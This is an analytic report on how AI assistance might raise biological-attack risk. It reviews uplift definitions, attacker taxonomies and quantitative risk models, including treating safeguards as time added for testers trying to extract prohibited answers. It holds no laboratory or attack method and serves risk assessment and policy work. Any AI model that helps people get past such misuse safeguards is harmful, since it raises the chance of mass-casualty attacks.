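# How AI Uplift Changes the Number and Capability of Potential Biological Attackers

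## Who counts as a potential attacker and what uplift means

A biological attack is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to harm people. Few people have the skills to carry one out. General-purpose AI systems can now explain technical material, plan work and suggest why an experiment failed, and researchers, AI developers and governments worry that these systems will supply some of the missing skills to people who want to do harm. If an AI tool makes a hard task faster, more people may be able to do it, but their number alone does not determine how much the risk rises, because nearly all of them have no wish to do harm. Estimating the added risk from the number of newly capable people requires several definitions, and these differ between published studies.

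### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI tool than with other available resources. A chatbot that correctly recites a textbook gives almost no uplift to somebody who already owns the textbook. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out the version of uplift those firms had converged on. Under that version, a model becomes a concern when it helps people with limited scientific expertise significantly more than other resources would, whether by reducing the expertise, resources or time they need. Policy writers use "marginal risk" for the corresponding increase in risk over what existing tools such as the internet already allow, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) explains.

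A person can try a task for the first time only once, either with an AI model or without it, so researchers measure uplift by comparing groups. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the usual design, in which one group gets the model, a control group does not, and the researchers attribute the difference in performance to the model.

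Measured uplift depends on what the control group may use. In May 2025, OpenAI's threshold used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, Anthropic's used the online resources available in 2023, and Amazon's used whatever research and tools were publicly available. Suppose one novice in a hundred could finish a task with the tools of 2021, and each year's new model adds one more. Every model looks nearly harmless when compared with the previous year's tools, but the fifth raises the number from one to six when compared with those of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as the argument for fixing a baseline year, but it also thinks a fixed year may prove too rigid in the long run, and it leaves the choice open.

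There is also a choice of units. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a ratio, the performance of the person with AI divided by the performance of the person alone:

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

The ratio of aided to unaided success is easy to grasp, but it is infinite when the person had no chance of succeeding unaided. It also leaves out the size of the group, so it cannot by itself give the number of capable people a tool adds, which a risk estimate needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 experts could finish a task unaided and 400 could with a tool, while 100 of 100,000 novices could finish it unaided and 1,000 could with the tool. The ratio is 2 for the experts and 10 for the novices, and the tool adds 200 capable experts and 900 capable novices. If there were only 1,000 novices with the same success rates, the ratio would still be 10, but the tool would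 add nine capable novices.

Uplift can mean three different changes. More people may become able to do the task, an attempt by someone who already had some chance may become more likely to succeed, or the work may take less time for the same chance of success (a speed-up). These changes overlap because people give up. Someone who would need ten months but would quit after six cannot, for risk purposes, do the task. If AI halves the work, that person finishes in five months. Someone prepared to spend two years would finish sooner and perhaps have time for a second attempt. The effect of a speed-up on risk therefore depends on how long people keep going, which is the starting point for time-based risk models.

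*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because it doesn't specify the study design, the quantity being estimated, or the direction of the effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift is too poorly defined to test as a single yes-or-no outcome, and that studies should measure success at several points in a procedure and record how people use the tool. That seems right for understanding what a tool does, but a risk estimate still needs a figure for how many people complete the whole procedure.

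### The kinds of actor

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study from the research organisation GovAI, sorts possible attackers into five bands by staffing, facilities and budget.

| Kind of actor | People | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | 1–5, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic, at home | $10,000–$1 million |
| Lone experts | 1–5, with PhDs in a relevant field | Possible access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million |
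| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million–$100 million |
| Moderately capable group, plausibly with state ties | More than tens of relevant PhDs | Purpose-built | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group, likely with state ties | A world-class team from industry and academia | State of the art | $100 million–$10 billion |

Righetti uses "lone" for an individual or a group of up to five who are not acting under the direction of a terrorist organisation or a state, even if they share its ideology. The budget bands overlap because states and non-state groups have spent similar amounts. By Righetti's figures, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, while South Africa's state biological programme cost about $30 million and Iraq's about $80 million. All three sums fit both the third and fourth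 bands, so budget alone is not enough to distinguish a cult from a government.

Studies define "novice" and "expert" differently. In general, an expert has advanced hands-on training in the relevant biology and a novice does not. Much of the difference is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and supervision and find hard to pass on in writing. Righetti's novice may hold a science degree and have several hundred thousand dollars. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, which excludes many of the people Righetti includes.

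Company policies vary at least as much. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of twelve AI developers as they stood in April 2026. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The Emirati company G42 describes an individual with only introductory biology experience, and Microsoft reserves "expert" for people with PhD-level education in related fields. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no particular actor. Zhang objects that policies often don't explain labels such as "well-resourced", so nobody can check whether an evaluation matched the attacker it was supposed to represent. This matters because the results of a trial that recruits science graduates may not apply to people who never studied science.

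These profiles also often omit how much time the attacker has, though Zhang lists time among six attributes that every profile should state. Anthropic did specify it in its May 2025 threshold, assuming an attacker with funding, no initial specialist expertise and up to a year to work.

Most of the quantitative work concerns lone actors, particularly novices. Righetti's main reason for this focus is that a risk estimate for AI should count only the risk that AI adds. If an actor could probably succeed already, near-term AI changes little. Righetti cites a 2024 assessment by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices, 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and, oddly, only 40–50% for somewhat capable groups. Even if those figures are wrong, novices have the most room to improve. There are also far more of them. By Righetti's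 count, people with science, technology, engineering or mathematics degrees outnumber biologists with laboratory PhDs by about a hundred to one. Researchers can also recruit novices for a trial, which they cannot do with a state weapons programme.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged states unlikely to mount large-scale biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, whereas non-state actors have a record of trying. That judgement applies to weapons as they were at the time. Righetti treats an estimate that covers only lone actors as closer to a lower bound on total biological risk, since the same AI system might also help groups and governments.

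### Spreading abilities and raising the ceiling

An AI tool can give more people abilities that others already have, or it can let the most able people do something nobody could do before. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) links these two effects to two types of software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly spread existing abilities. They gather scattered knowledge, explain it at a beginner's level and point out things the user did not know to ask about. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data, help design proteins or other biological agents. They mainly raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm that the most capable actor could cause. The paper considers four cases: neither type of tool, either one alone, and both together. With both, more people could reach the higher ceiling.

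Sandbrink expected advice to transfer some kinds of skill better than others. An AI assistant may be largely unable to teach physical skill, such as handling laboratory equipment well. It might be able to pass on the small adjustments that experienced workers make but rarely write down, because these can be put into words, and the same is true of knowledge spread across several specialities. How much of the gap between novices and experts is due to physical skill is an empirical question, and in 2023 Sandbrink called the risks largely speculative.

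The type of tool does not strictly determine the type of effect, either. Sandbrink expected that design tools might one day lower barriers for less skilled people and that language models might become better at design than the specialised tools. Both types have multiplied since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

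The two effects change a risk estimate in different ways. Spreading an ability raises the number of people who could cause a harm of roughly known size. Raising the ceiling may leave the number of people almost unchanged but increase the harm that a few of them could do, which a count of potential attackers would not measure. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit that does research for the government, agreed that AI shortens timelines and widens the range of actors, but thought it highly unlikely that AI would give an unskilled actor dramatic capabilities. MITRE made that second judgement two years ago, about much weaker models than today's.

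### Ability, intent and persistence

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI assistance could give orders of magnitude more people the required skills, and that the risks would therefore grow by orders of magnitude. This holds only if the newly skilled people are as likely to attack, and as persistent, as those who already had the skills. *Dark Speculation* (2025), drawing on the writer Holden Karnofsky, describes people with the know-how and people who want to attack as groups with little or no overlap. On this view, AI raises the risk only by helping people who want to attack acquire the skills, however many other people also acquire them.

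The capable population is the number of people who could succeed if they tried, though nearly all of them would never try. The intent rate is the share of a population that starts an attempt in a given year. Biological attacks have been rare, and specialists dispute how often people attempt them. Attacks can be rare even when the capable population is large, as long as the intent rate is low enough.

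The effect of a larger capable population depends heavily on the newcomers' rate of intent, as some invented numbers show. If 100,000 people are capable of an attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance of starting an attempt in a given year, there will be 0.1 attempts a year on average, or one a decade. If a tool then raises the capable population to a million and the newcomers have the same intent rate, attempts rise tenfold, to one a year. If their rate is a tenth as high, the 900,000 newcomers add only 0.09 attempts a year, bringing the total to 0.19.

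A lower intent rate among newcomers is plausible. People Righetti interviewed suggested that trained biologists might be more likely than others to consider an attack because they know the option exists. Righetti adds that people who expect to succeed may be more willing to try. But greater confidence could also raise the intent rate. Sandbrink warned that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more people may attempt it, whether or not the assistants are as useful as people believe. A tool may therefore change both ability and intent, even though they are separate quantities.

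Persistence is the third quantity. Many people who intend to attack will not work at it for long, plausibly because easier forms of violence are open to them, so a success rate means little unless it specifies the amount of effort. Righetti includes persistence in the success rate, averaging over people who stop early and people who carry on. Clymer and colleagues use two separate curves, one for how the chance of success rises with time spent and one for how much time people will spend. Discounting Righetti's success rate for people who give up would therefore count that effect twice.

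Studies define an attempt differently, so combining a count of attempts from one with a success rate from another can give the wrong number of successes. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt once a novice has spent more than two weeks on the effort, while Righetti counts one after roughly a month. Suppose that twenty people pass the two-week mark, ten of them are still working after a month, and one eventually succeeds. The first definition gives twenty attempts with a 5% success rate, and the second gives ten attempts with a 10% success rate. Both imply one success, but multiplying the twenty attempts by the 10% rate would give two.

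## How planning time and success rate combine into added risk

In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues built a small mathematical model of how a speed-up changes risk when people differ in how long they keep trying. The model is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and is meant to help an AI developer judge whether an AI assistant's safeguards are strong enough. The mathematics applies to any harm that would take a lone novice weeks or months of work, not just biological harm.

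### The model

The model has four inputs. The number of attempts in a year is $a$, and the damage to expect from one successful attempt, in deaths or in money, is $D$. The effort distribution $f(t)$ gives the share of attempts whose makers are willing to invest time $t$ and no more. The success curve $p(t)$ gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person invests time $t$. The expected damage in a year is then

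$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The integral is a weighted average. For each length of time, it multiplies the chance of success by the share of attempts that stop there, then adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average is 1%, there are 20 attempts a year, and each success would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of successes is 0.2 a year, or one every five years, and the expected damage is 200 deaths a year.

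Uplift in this model is the risk with the AI minus the risk without it. Since $a$, $D$ and $f(t)$ are the same in both cases, the subtraction simplifies to

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{AI}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\right] f(t)\,dt$$

In Clymer and colleagues' paper, the equation for the risk without AI mistakenly uses the with-AI curve. This report uses the no-AI curve, which matches their definitions.

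Doubling either the number of attempts or the damage doubles the uplift, but it doesn't change the ratio between the risk with AI and the risk without it. A developer who knew both success curves and the effort distribution, but not how many people attempt an attack, could therefore calculate that an AI model doubles the risk, but not how many deaths that adds.

Many risk models use a simpler product. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success. The integral replaces the probability of success. It separates the difficulty of the task from how long people keep trying, which is useful because an AI tool may change only the difficulty.

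Clymer and colleagues propose that specialists on the threat estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the effort distribution and the no-AI curve. The same specialists would use tests of the AI model's abilities to estimate the with-AI curve. Clymer and colleagues don't measure any of these inputs themselves.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 100 attempts by novices, 60 stop after one month, 25 after three, 10 after six and 5 after twelve. Without AI, the chance of success is zero at one month, 0.5% at two, 1% at three, 4% at six, 8% at twelve and 10% at twenty-four. If an AI tool halves the time needed to reach any given chance of success, a novice who stops after three months gets as far as they would have in six months without it, so their chance of success rises from 1% to 4%.

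| Stops after | Attempts | Chance without AI | Expected successes | Chance with AI | Expected successes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 months | 25 | 1% | 0.25 | 4% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 6 months | 10 | 4% | 0.40 | 8% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 12 months | 5 | 8% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | | 1.05 | | 2.60 | 1.55 |

Expected successes rise from 1.05 to 2.6, and almost half of the gain comes from the 25 people who stop at three months. The five most persistent people gain little because they were already near the top of the curve. The 60 who stop after a month are still near the bottom, and they contribute 0.3 only because there are so many.

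Without the tool, the fifteen people who last six months or longer account for about three-quarters of the expected successes. Righetti finds that successes are even more concentrated among persistent people in survey estimates for science graduates. He concludes that an AI system could raise the overall success rate much only if it helped people who now stop after three to six months.

Righetti also gives a smaller example, in which eight of ten people stop after one month and the other two continue for three. One month allows one try, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three tries, with a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is 1.8, but rises to five if AI lets everyone fit three tries into one month. The whole increase comes from the eight people who work for only one month. Three independent tries at 10% each would give only a 27% chance, so the 50% figure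 implies that people get better with practice. The example also gives no extra benefit to the two who stay for three months, although they could now make nine tries.

Even if one speed-up has a small effect, the next may have a larger one. The table below continues the novice example through further halvings. It assumes that the success curve is straight between the stated points and stays at 10% after twenty-four months.

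| Time needed, compared with no AI | Expected successes per 100 attempts | Added by this halving |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.05 | |
| A half | 2.6 | 1.55 |
| A quarter | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| An eighth | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| A sixteenth | 9.2 | 2.0 |

The second and third halvings add more than the first because they move the largest group, the people who give up after a month, onto the steeper part of the curve. Later halvings add less because the total cannot exceed ten.

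The same AI tool can also add more risk when the task gets easier for reasons unrelated to AI, so an uplift estimate can go out of date even if the AI model has not changed. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that helped write the safety case, warns in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, that the non-AI parts of a route to harm may become easier and that developers will need to revisit their assumptions. In the example, if better laboratory products had already halved the time needed, the AI tool would add 2.1 successes per 100 attempts instead of 1.55.

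### When a speed-up has a large effect

For a small speed-up there is a simple approximation. If a tool lets people get through a fraction $g$ more work in each month, it raises the average chance of success by about

$$g\int_0^\infty t\,p'(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $p'(t)$ is the slope of the no-AI success curve. A person who stops at time $t$ gains the equivalent of $gt$ extra months, and each extra month is worth whatever the curve rises by at that point. The result is large only if many people stop where the curve is rising steeply, or just before.

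If a tool lets people do 10% more work a month, someone in the novice example who stops at three months gains the equivalent of 0.3 months. The curve there climbs by one percentage point a month, so their chance of success rises by 0.3 points. Someone who stops at twelve months gains 1.2 months, but the curve there climbs by only a sixth of a point a month, so their chance rises by 0.2 points.

According to Righetti, if nearly everybody drops out early, few people are realistic threats and AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to change that, while if nearly everybody carries on for years, most of them become experts and would succeed without AI. A speed-up has the largest effect between these extremes. The added risk therefore depends on how long would-be attackers keep trying compared with how long the task takes, and knowing that they are persistent doesn't settle whether AI adds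 much. The evidence on when they give up comes from a small number of past plots.

The shape of the success curve matters as much. Suppose a task offers no chance of success before 24 months of work and a 10% chance from then on, and the 100 novices stop at the same times as before. None of them lasts 24 months, so the expected number of successes is zero. It remains zero with a tool that cuts the required time by a third, to 16 months. If a tool cuts the time by half, to 12 months, the five most persistent novices work long enough to have a 10% chance each, and the expected number of successes rises to 0.5.

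For a task like this, a trial could measure a real and sizeable time saving that had no effect on risk, while a slightly larger saving could have a sudden effect. The approximation above also fails here because it requires a reasonably smooth curve. Real success curves probably lie between the two cases, since people differ in talent and prior training and would not all become able to succeed in the same month.

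Even when many people stop just short of a steep rise, something else may hold them back. For example, AI may speed up only part of the work. If planning takes a third of the time and practical work takes the rest, halving the planning time shortens a six-month project to five months. Applying the same change to the whole curve in the novice example raises expected successes from 1.05 to 1.36, compared with 2.6 when the tool halves the time for all the work. Studies that measure a speed-up on one task need this correction before anyone applies their results to a whole project, which requires knowing how the time divides between tasks.

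There may also be a barrier that more time doesn't remove. Righetti treats success in the laboratory and success in the operation as separate probabilities, since a person who could do the science in ideal conditions may still fail for other reasons, including arrest. Suppose half of the people who would otherwise succeed fail in this way, with or without AI. Expected successes then rise from 0.525 to 1.3, which halves the gain but leaves the ratio unchanged.

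*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* generalizes the argument. An attack requires success at several stages, and the overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Even very large uplift at a stage that depends on information may therefore add little to the overall probability if another stage remains very unlikely to succeed. If one stage has a 1% chance of success and AI raises another from 10% to 90%, the overall chance rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. It cannot exceed 1% while the first stage's chance stays at 1%, but it has still risen ninefold, which could matter with enough attempts.

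The same paper argues that laboratory automation and biological design tools are eroding the physical and tacit-knowledge barriers, so the protection these barriers give should be treated as temporary and monitored. It also points out that some stages can be passed in more than one way, so a model that allows for only one underestimates the chance of success. None of the works it cites shows a complete attack, and the paper assigns no overall probability. I would therefore use its argument only to identify where a calculation could go wrong.

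### Relative and absolute gains

Suppose experts attempting the same task have a 50% chance of success after one month, 55% after two, 58% after three and 60% from six months on, and that they stop at the same times as the novices. Out of 100 attempts, 53.5 succeed without AI, and 57 succeed if AI halves the time needed.

| | Without AI | Time halved | Relative gain | Gain per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
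| Novices | 1.05 | 2.6 | 148% | 1.55 |
| Experts | 53.5 | 57 | 7% | 3.5 |
| Novices, task needing 24 months | 0 | 0.5 | No finite figure | 0.5 |

Experts have the smallest relative gain but the largest absolute gain, because relative gain depends heavily on the starting success rate. A group that almost never succeeds can double its rate with very few extra successes, while a group that succeeds more than half the time cannot double its rate.

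The added expected damage is the absolute gain in success rate per attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage per success. With these numbers, novices add more successes than experts once they make about 2.3 times as many attempts. If a successful expert would do three times as much damage as a successful novice, novices add more expected damage once they make about 6.8 times as many attempts.

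*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the same distinction for organised actors. States and groups with similar resources may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities. According to the review, experts are likely to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while lone actors are likely to remain limited by the physical work. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each group, which would avoid averaging large and small ratios into a figure that is accurate for none of them.

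*Who Should We Fear More*, a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson, models an attack as a chain of independent steps. It assumes that a few actors are very powerful and many are weak, and that the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. If an attack happened in this model, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source.

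To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a strong actor passes each step 90% of the time, a weak actor passes 50% of the time, and there are 100 weak actors for every strong one. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds 35% of the time and each weak actor about 0.1%, so the strong actor accounts for most of the expected successes. Over three steps, the rates are 73% and 12.5%, and the 100 weak actors together account for about seventeen times as many expected successes as the strong one. An AI tool that takes over whole steps could cause this shift toward weak actors. However, the model leaves out time, so it cannot represent people who would eventually pass every step but give up first.

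### Safeguards as added time

Clymer and colleagues use the same curves to represent safeguards. They assume that a person using the AI model before mitigation, when it answers every request, reaches a given chance of success after a certain number of requests. With safeguards in place, the person needs the same requests answered, but getting the answers takes longer. The person therefore reaches the same chance of success later, and the success curve moves to the right. The developer estimates the delay by paying testers to try to obtain prohibited answers and recording how long it takes them.

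In the novice example, the AI tool cuts the time needed to reach a 4% chance of success from six months to three. Safeguards that add three months by that point would cancel this gain. If safeguards instead add back half of the time saved at every point on the curve, work that takes six months without AI would take four and a half with the tool. Expected successes per 100 attempts would then be about 1.57, compared with 2.6 for the tool without safeguards and 1.05 without AI, so the safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the uplift in this case.

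If safeguards are so strong that they take up more of attackers' time than the tool saves, the with-AI curve falls below the no-AI curve and the formula gives a negative uplift. This would mean that access to the AI reduces the risk by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers might lose time this way, but others would give up on the tool and work without it. A cautious estimate should therefore count negative uplift as zero.

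Safeguards may also fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure, in which novices begin attempts on random dates and the protected model starts to behave like the unprotected one on a chosen date. A novice partway through an attempt keeps the chance of success already reached, which then rises along the unprotected model's steeper curve. In their published example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold and later levelled off at a higher rate.

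The three months come from example settings, not from data. The hypothetical developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would leave two months to spare. The delay exists because attackers still need time to do the work after the safeguards fail. A more capable AI model would shorten the delay, so the developer would have less time to react just as the possible harm increased. Clymer and colleagues accept that a one-month response is too slow for harms that somebody could cause within days, and leave such threats as an open problem.

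The simulation makes three assumptions of its own. The first is that failed safeguards give no remaining protection, which is cautious. The second is that a person's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and the AI model available to them. The third is that the failure changes neither the number nor the timing of attempts, which is hard to defend because news of a failure could prompt people to start. The printed pseudo-code, however, counts the progress a person made before the failure twice. If the simulation did the same, it overstated the later risk, and the threshold would have taken longer than three months to cross.

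### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the main model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. This defense works better for some assumptions than for others.

The most doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, because a tool may change intent as well as ability. Suppose that in the novice example the AI tool halves the time needed and also raises the number of attempts from 100 to 150, with the newcomers as persistent as everyone else. Expected successes then rise from 1.05 to 3.9, an uplift of 2.85, compared with 1.55 if attempts had stayed at 100.

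Entering the higher number of attempts does not fix this. The model would apply 150 attempts to both cases, with and without AI, and give an uplift of about 2.33. This is too low because the model would subtract the successes that the extra 50 people would have had without AI, when they would never have started without it. To reach 2.85, the developer would have to enter 184 attempts, more than occur in either case. A conservative input can make up for the error only if the developer has already estimated how AI changes the number of attempts, and the assumption was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

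The added risk also depends on how long the newcomers keep trying. If all 50 gave up after a month, they would add only 0.25 successes and the uplift would be 1.8. People drawn in because the task now looks easy might well give up that quickly.

The assumption that AI affects risk only through the time needed is also too narrow. AI might increase the damage from a success or encourage people to persist for longer. It could also raise the maximum chance of success achievable with unlimited time, which is 10% in the novice example. The equations can accommodate this last effect because experts may draw the with-AI curve in any shape. The other two effects would require separate values of $D$ and $f(t)$ with and without AI. Adding these is mathematically easy, but experts would have to estimate several more numbers about which they know very little.

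Setting a two-week minimum for an attempt means assuming that nobody succeeds faster, which is reasonable for a difficult task without AI. With a large enough speed-up, people who would have given up after ten days could succeed within that time, so they need to be counted too. They may be the largest group if most people lose interest early.

The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual chances, even if one person's success makes another's more likely, provided those chances are right. But this dependence makes successes more likely to cluster. One success every year and a one-in-ten chance each year of ten successes have the same average, but a government would prepare for them differently.

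The remaining two assumptions concern safeguards. The first is that people make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model. The second is that they make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain nothing from more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting that number at an upper bound, to be conservative, but in their equation for the delay, overstating it makes the safeguards look stronger and the risk look lower, at least if the rest of the success curve stays the same. If each request takes an extra day of effort, assuming that a person needs twenty requests instead of ten raises the estimated delay from ten days to twenty.

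They also don't list the assumption that people who stop at three months are as able as people who work for six. If that is wrong, halving the time needed won't give the first group the chance of success that the second group used to have. Righetti suggests that people who expect to succeed may be willing to try for longer. In that case, the success observed at six months partly reflects who is still trying, and people who stop early would gain less from AI than the calculation implies. In the novice example, if the three-month group reached 2.5% with the tool instead of 4%, total successes would be about 2.2 instead of 2.6.

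Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They also warn that overly conservative inputs risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Because the model multiplies its inputs, a developer who sets the number of attempts, the damage and the gain in success each at twice the best guess gets an uplift estimate eight times the best guess.

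*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method that shows how uncertain the risk estimate is. Experts separately estimate how AI changes the actors, their attempts, their success and the damage, compared with a baseline of little or no AI use. A computer then draws values at random from the experts' ranges many times, which produces a range for the total risk instead of one deliberately high figure. The method would also let the number of attempts change with AI. But in biology the ranges would still come from judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that there are too few attacks to check such estimates against outcomes, so better ways of collecting expert estimates can make them more precise without showing that they are correct.

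## How many people could attack and how many would try

The time-based model needs a yearly number of attempts but has no way of producing one. Righetti derives it from the number of people in the world with different levels of training. His model covers one kind of attack, in which a person working alone or with up to four others makes a known virus and releases it, causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Expected deaths per year are the product of six factors:

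$$A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

$A$ is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the work. $L$ is the share of them who could make the virus in a functioning laboratory if nobody interfered, and $O$ is the share of those who could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. $R$ is the intent rate, $E$ is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does. The capable population is $A \times L \times O$.

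### The baseline

Righetti runs the calculation separately for people with laboratory-based biology PhDs, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("graduates" below), and everyone else.

| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05–0.1% |
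| Operational success | 65–67% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent rate, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The population counts start from the number of relevant degrees that universities in the United States award each year, about 2,600 PhDs and 435,000 bachelor's degrees. Righetti multiplies these by the number of year-groups still of working age, but discounts the older ones because fewer people took such degrees then and because skills go out of date. For PhDs, this reduces 45 year-groups to the equivalent of 16. He then keeps the roughly 60% who could afford the work and scales up to the whole world. This gives about 100,000 PhDs, which he raises to 150,000 after a comparison with private sources. His 90% credible interval runs from 40,000 to 400,000,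 a tenfold range, even though he rates the evidence for this factor as high.

The laboratory success rate averages over people who give up early and those who carry on, so it corresponds to the integral in the time-based model. The people Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about it. Some thought even a PhD biologist would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. His intervals are 5–50% for PhDs and 0.1–4% for graduates.

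In the summary tables, Righetti mislabels the operational success rate as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The same figures are success rates in the text and the arithmetic. For example, of the 33,000 PhDs who could do the laboratory work, 22,000, or about 65%, could complete an attack. A reader who took the label literally would get a capable population about two and a half times too large.

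The operational success rate for graduates also varies, from 26% in most tables to 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text. It is hard to estimate partly because it applies only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. They are probably more capable than average, so Righetti adjusts upward from about 20% for novices in general. His comparisons outside biology don't narrow the range much. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. The choice of rate has little effect on the baseline. Using 50% instead of 26% for both non-PhD groups raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.20%.

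The intent rate is harder to estimate. Righetti looked at records of people who sought biological weapons, which suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. He also used attempts on US presidents as a rough guide to how often anyone tries something this extreme, which gives about 0.1 per million. For graduates, he chose a rate between the two, 0.03, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may miss most cases. They show about eight US incidents involving one toxin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the country have the intent.

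If the intent rates are applied to everyone in the table, about 2.6 people a year worldwide would start an attempt, and roughly one in 330 of them could succeed. That is surprisingly high, given that several experts described such attempts to Righetti as plausible once-in-a-generation events. An appendix to his study gives a much lower intent rate of about one person in a billion per year, with an interval from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The main model's rate for graduates, one in 33 million, is above that interval.

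Righetti bases his estimate of the chance that a release starts an epidemic partly on private conversations, and he deliberately publishes less of his reasoning for it. He uses the record of natural epidemics to estimate deaths, and gives an interval of 100,000 to 10 million.

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations and estimates a capable population of 89,000 (interval 23,000 to 405,000) and a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attack (interval 0.02% to 1.4%). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on such estimates. The bound is loose, because the chance of seeing no such epidemic in twenty years is 97% at 0.15% a year and still about 75% at 1.4% a year.

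### A tenfold rise in ability and a sevenfold rise in risk

Righetti's main scenario assumes no new safeguards and an AI system that enables an extra 10% of graduates to do the laboratory work and helps them produce a satisfactory plan for the rest of the attack. The capable population rises to 981,000 (interval 206,000 to 4.87 million), about eleven times the baseline. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.05% (interval 0.15% to 12.75%), seven times the baseline.

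The two increases differ because most of the newly capable people come from groups in which few people intend to attack. The central values in Righetti's tables are enough to show this, although their totals differ slightly from his simulation's.

| | Able, baseline | Able, with AI | Attempts by able people per 1,000 years, baseline | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 6.0 | 12.1 |
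| Graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 1.6 | 34.3 |
| Everyone else | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| All | 124,000 | 1,132,000 | 8.1 | 56.8 |

In the baseline, PhDs are a sixth of the capable population but make about three-quarters of the attempts that could succeed. With AI, their share of the capable population falls below 4%, which lowers the average intent rate among capable people from 0.065 to 0.050 per million. As a result, the number of capable people rises ninefold but attempts rise only sevenfold. One attempt in five starts an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16% in the baseline and 1.14% with AI.

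The average would have fallen further, to 0.030 per million, if Righetti had not changed the intent rates. He doubles them for graduates and everyone else because he thinks more people might try once they know that AI makes success more likely. He also changes laboratory success for all three groups. The next table adds his assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
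|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Intent rates double for graduates and everyone else | 1.14% |

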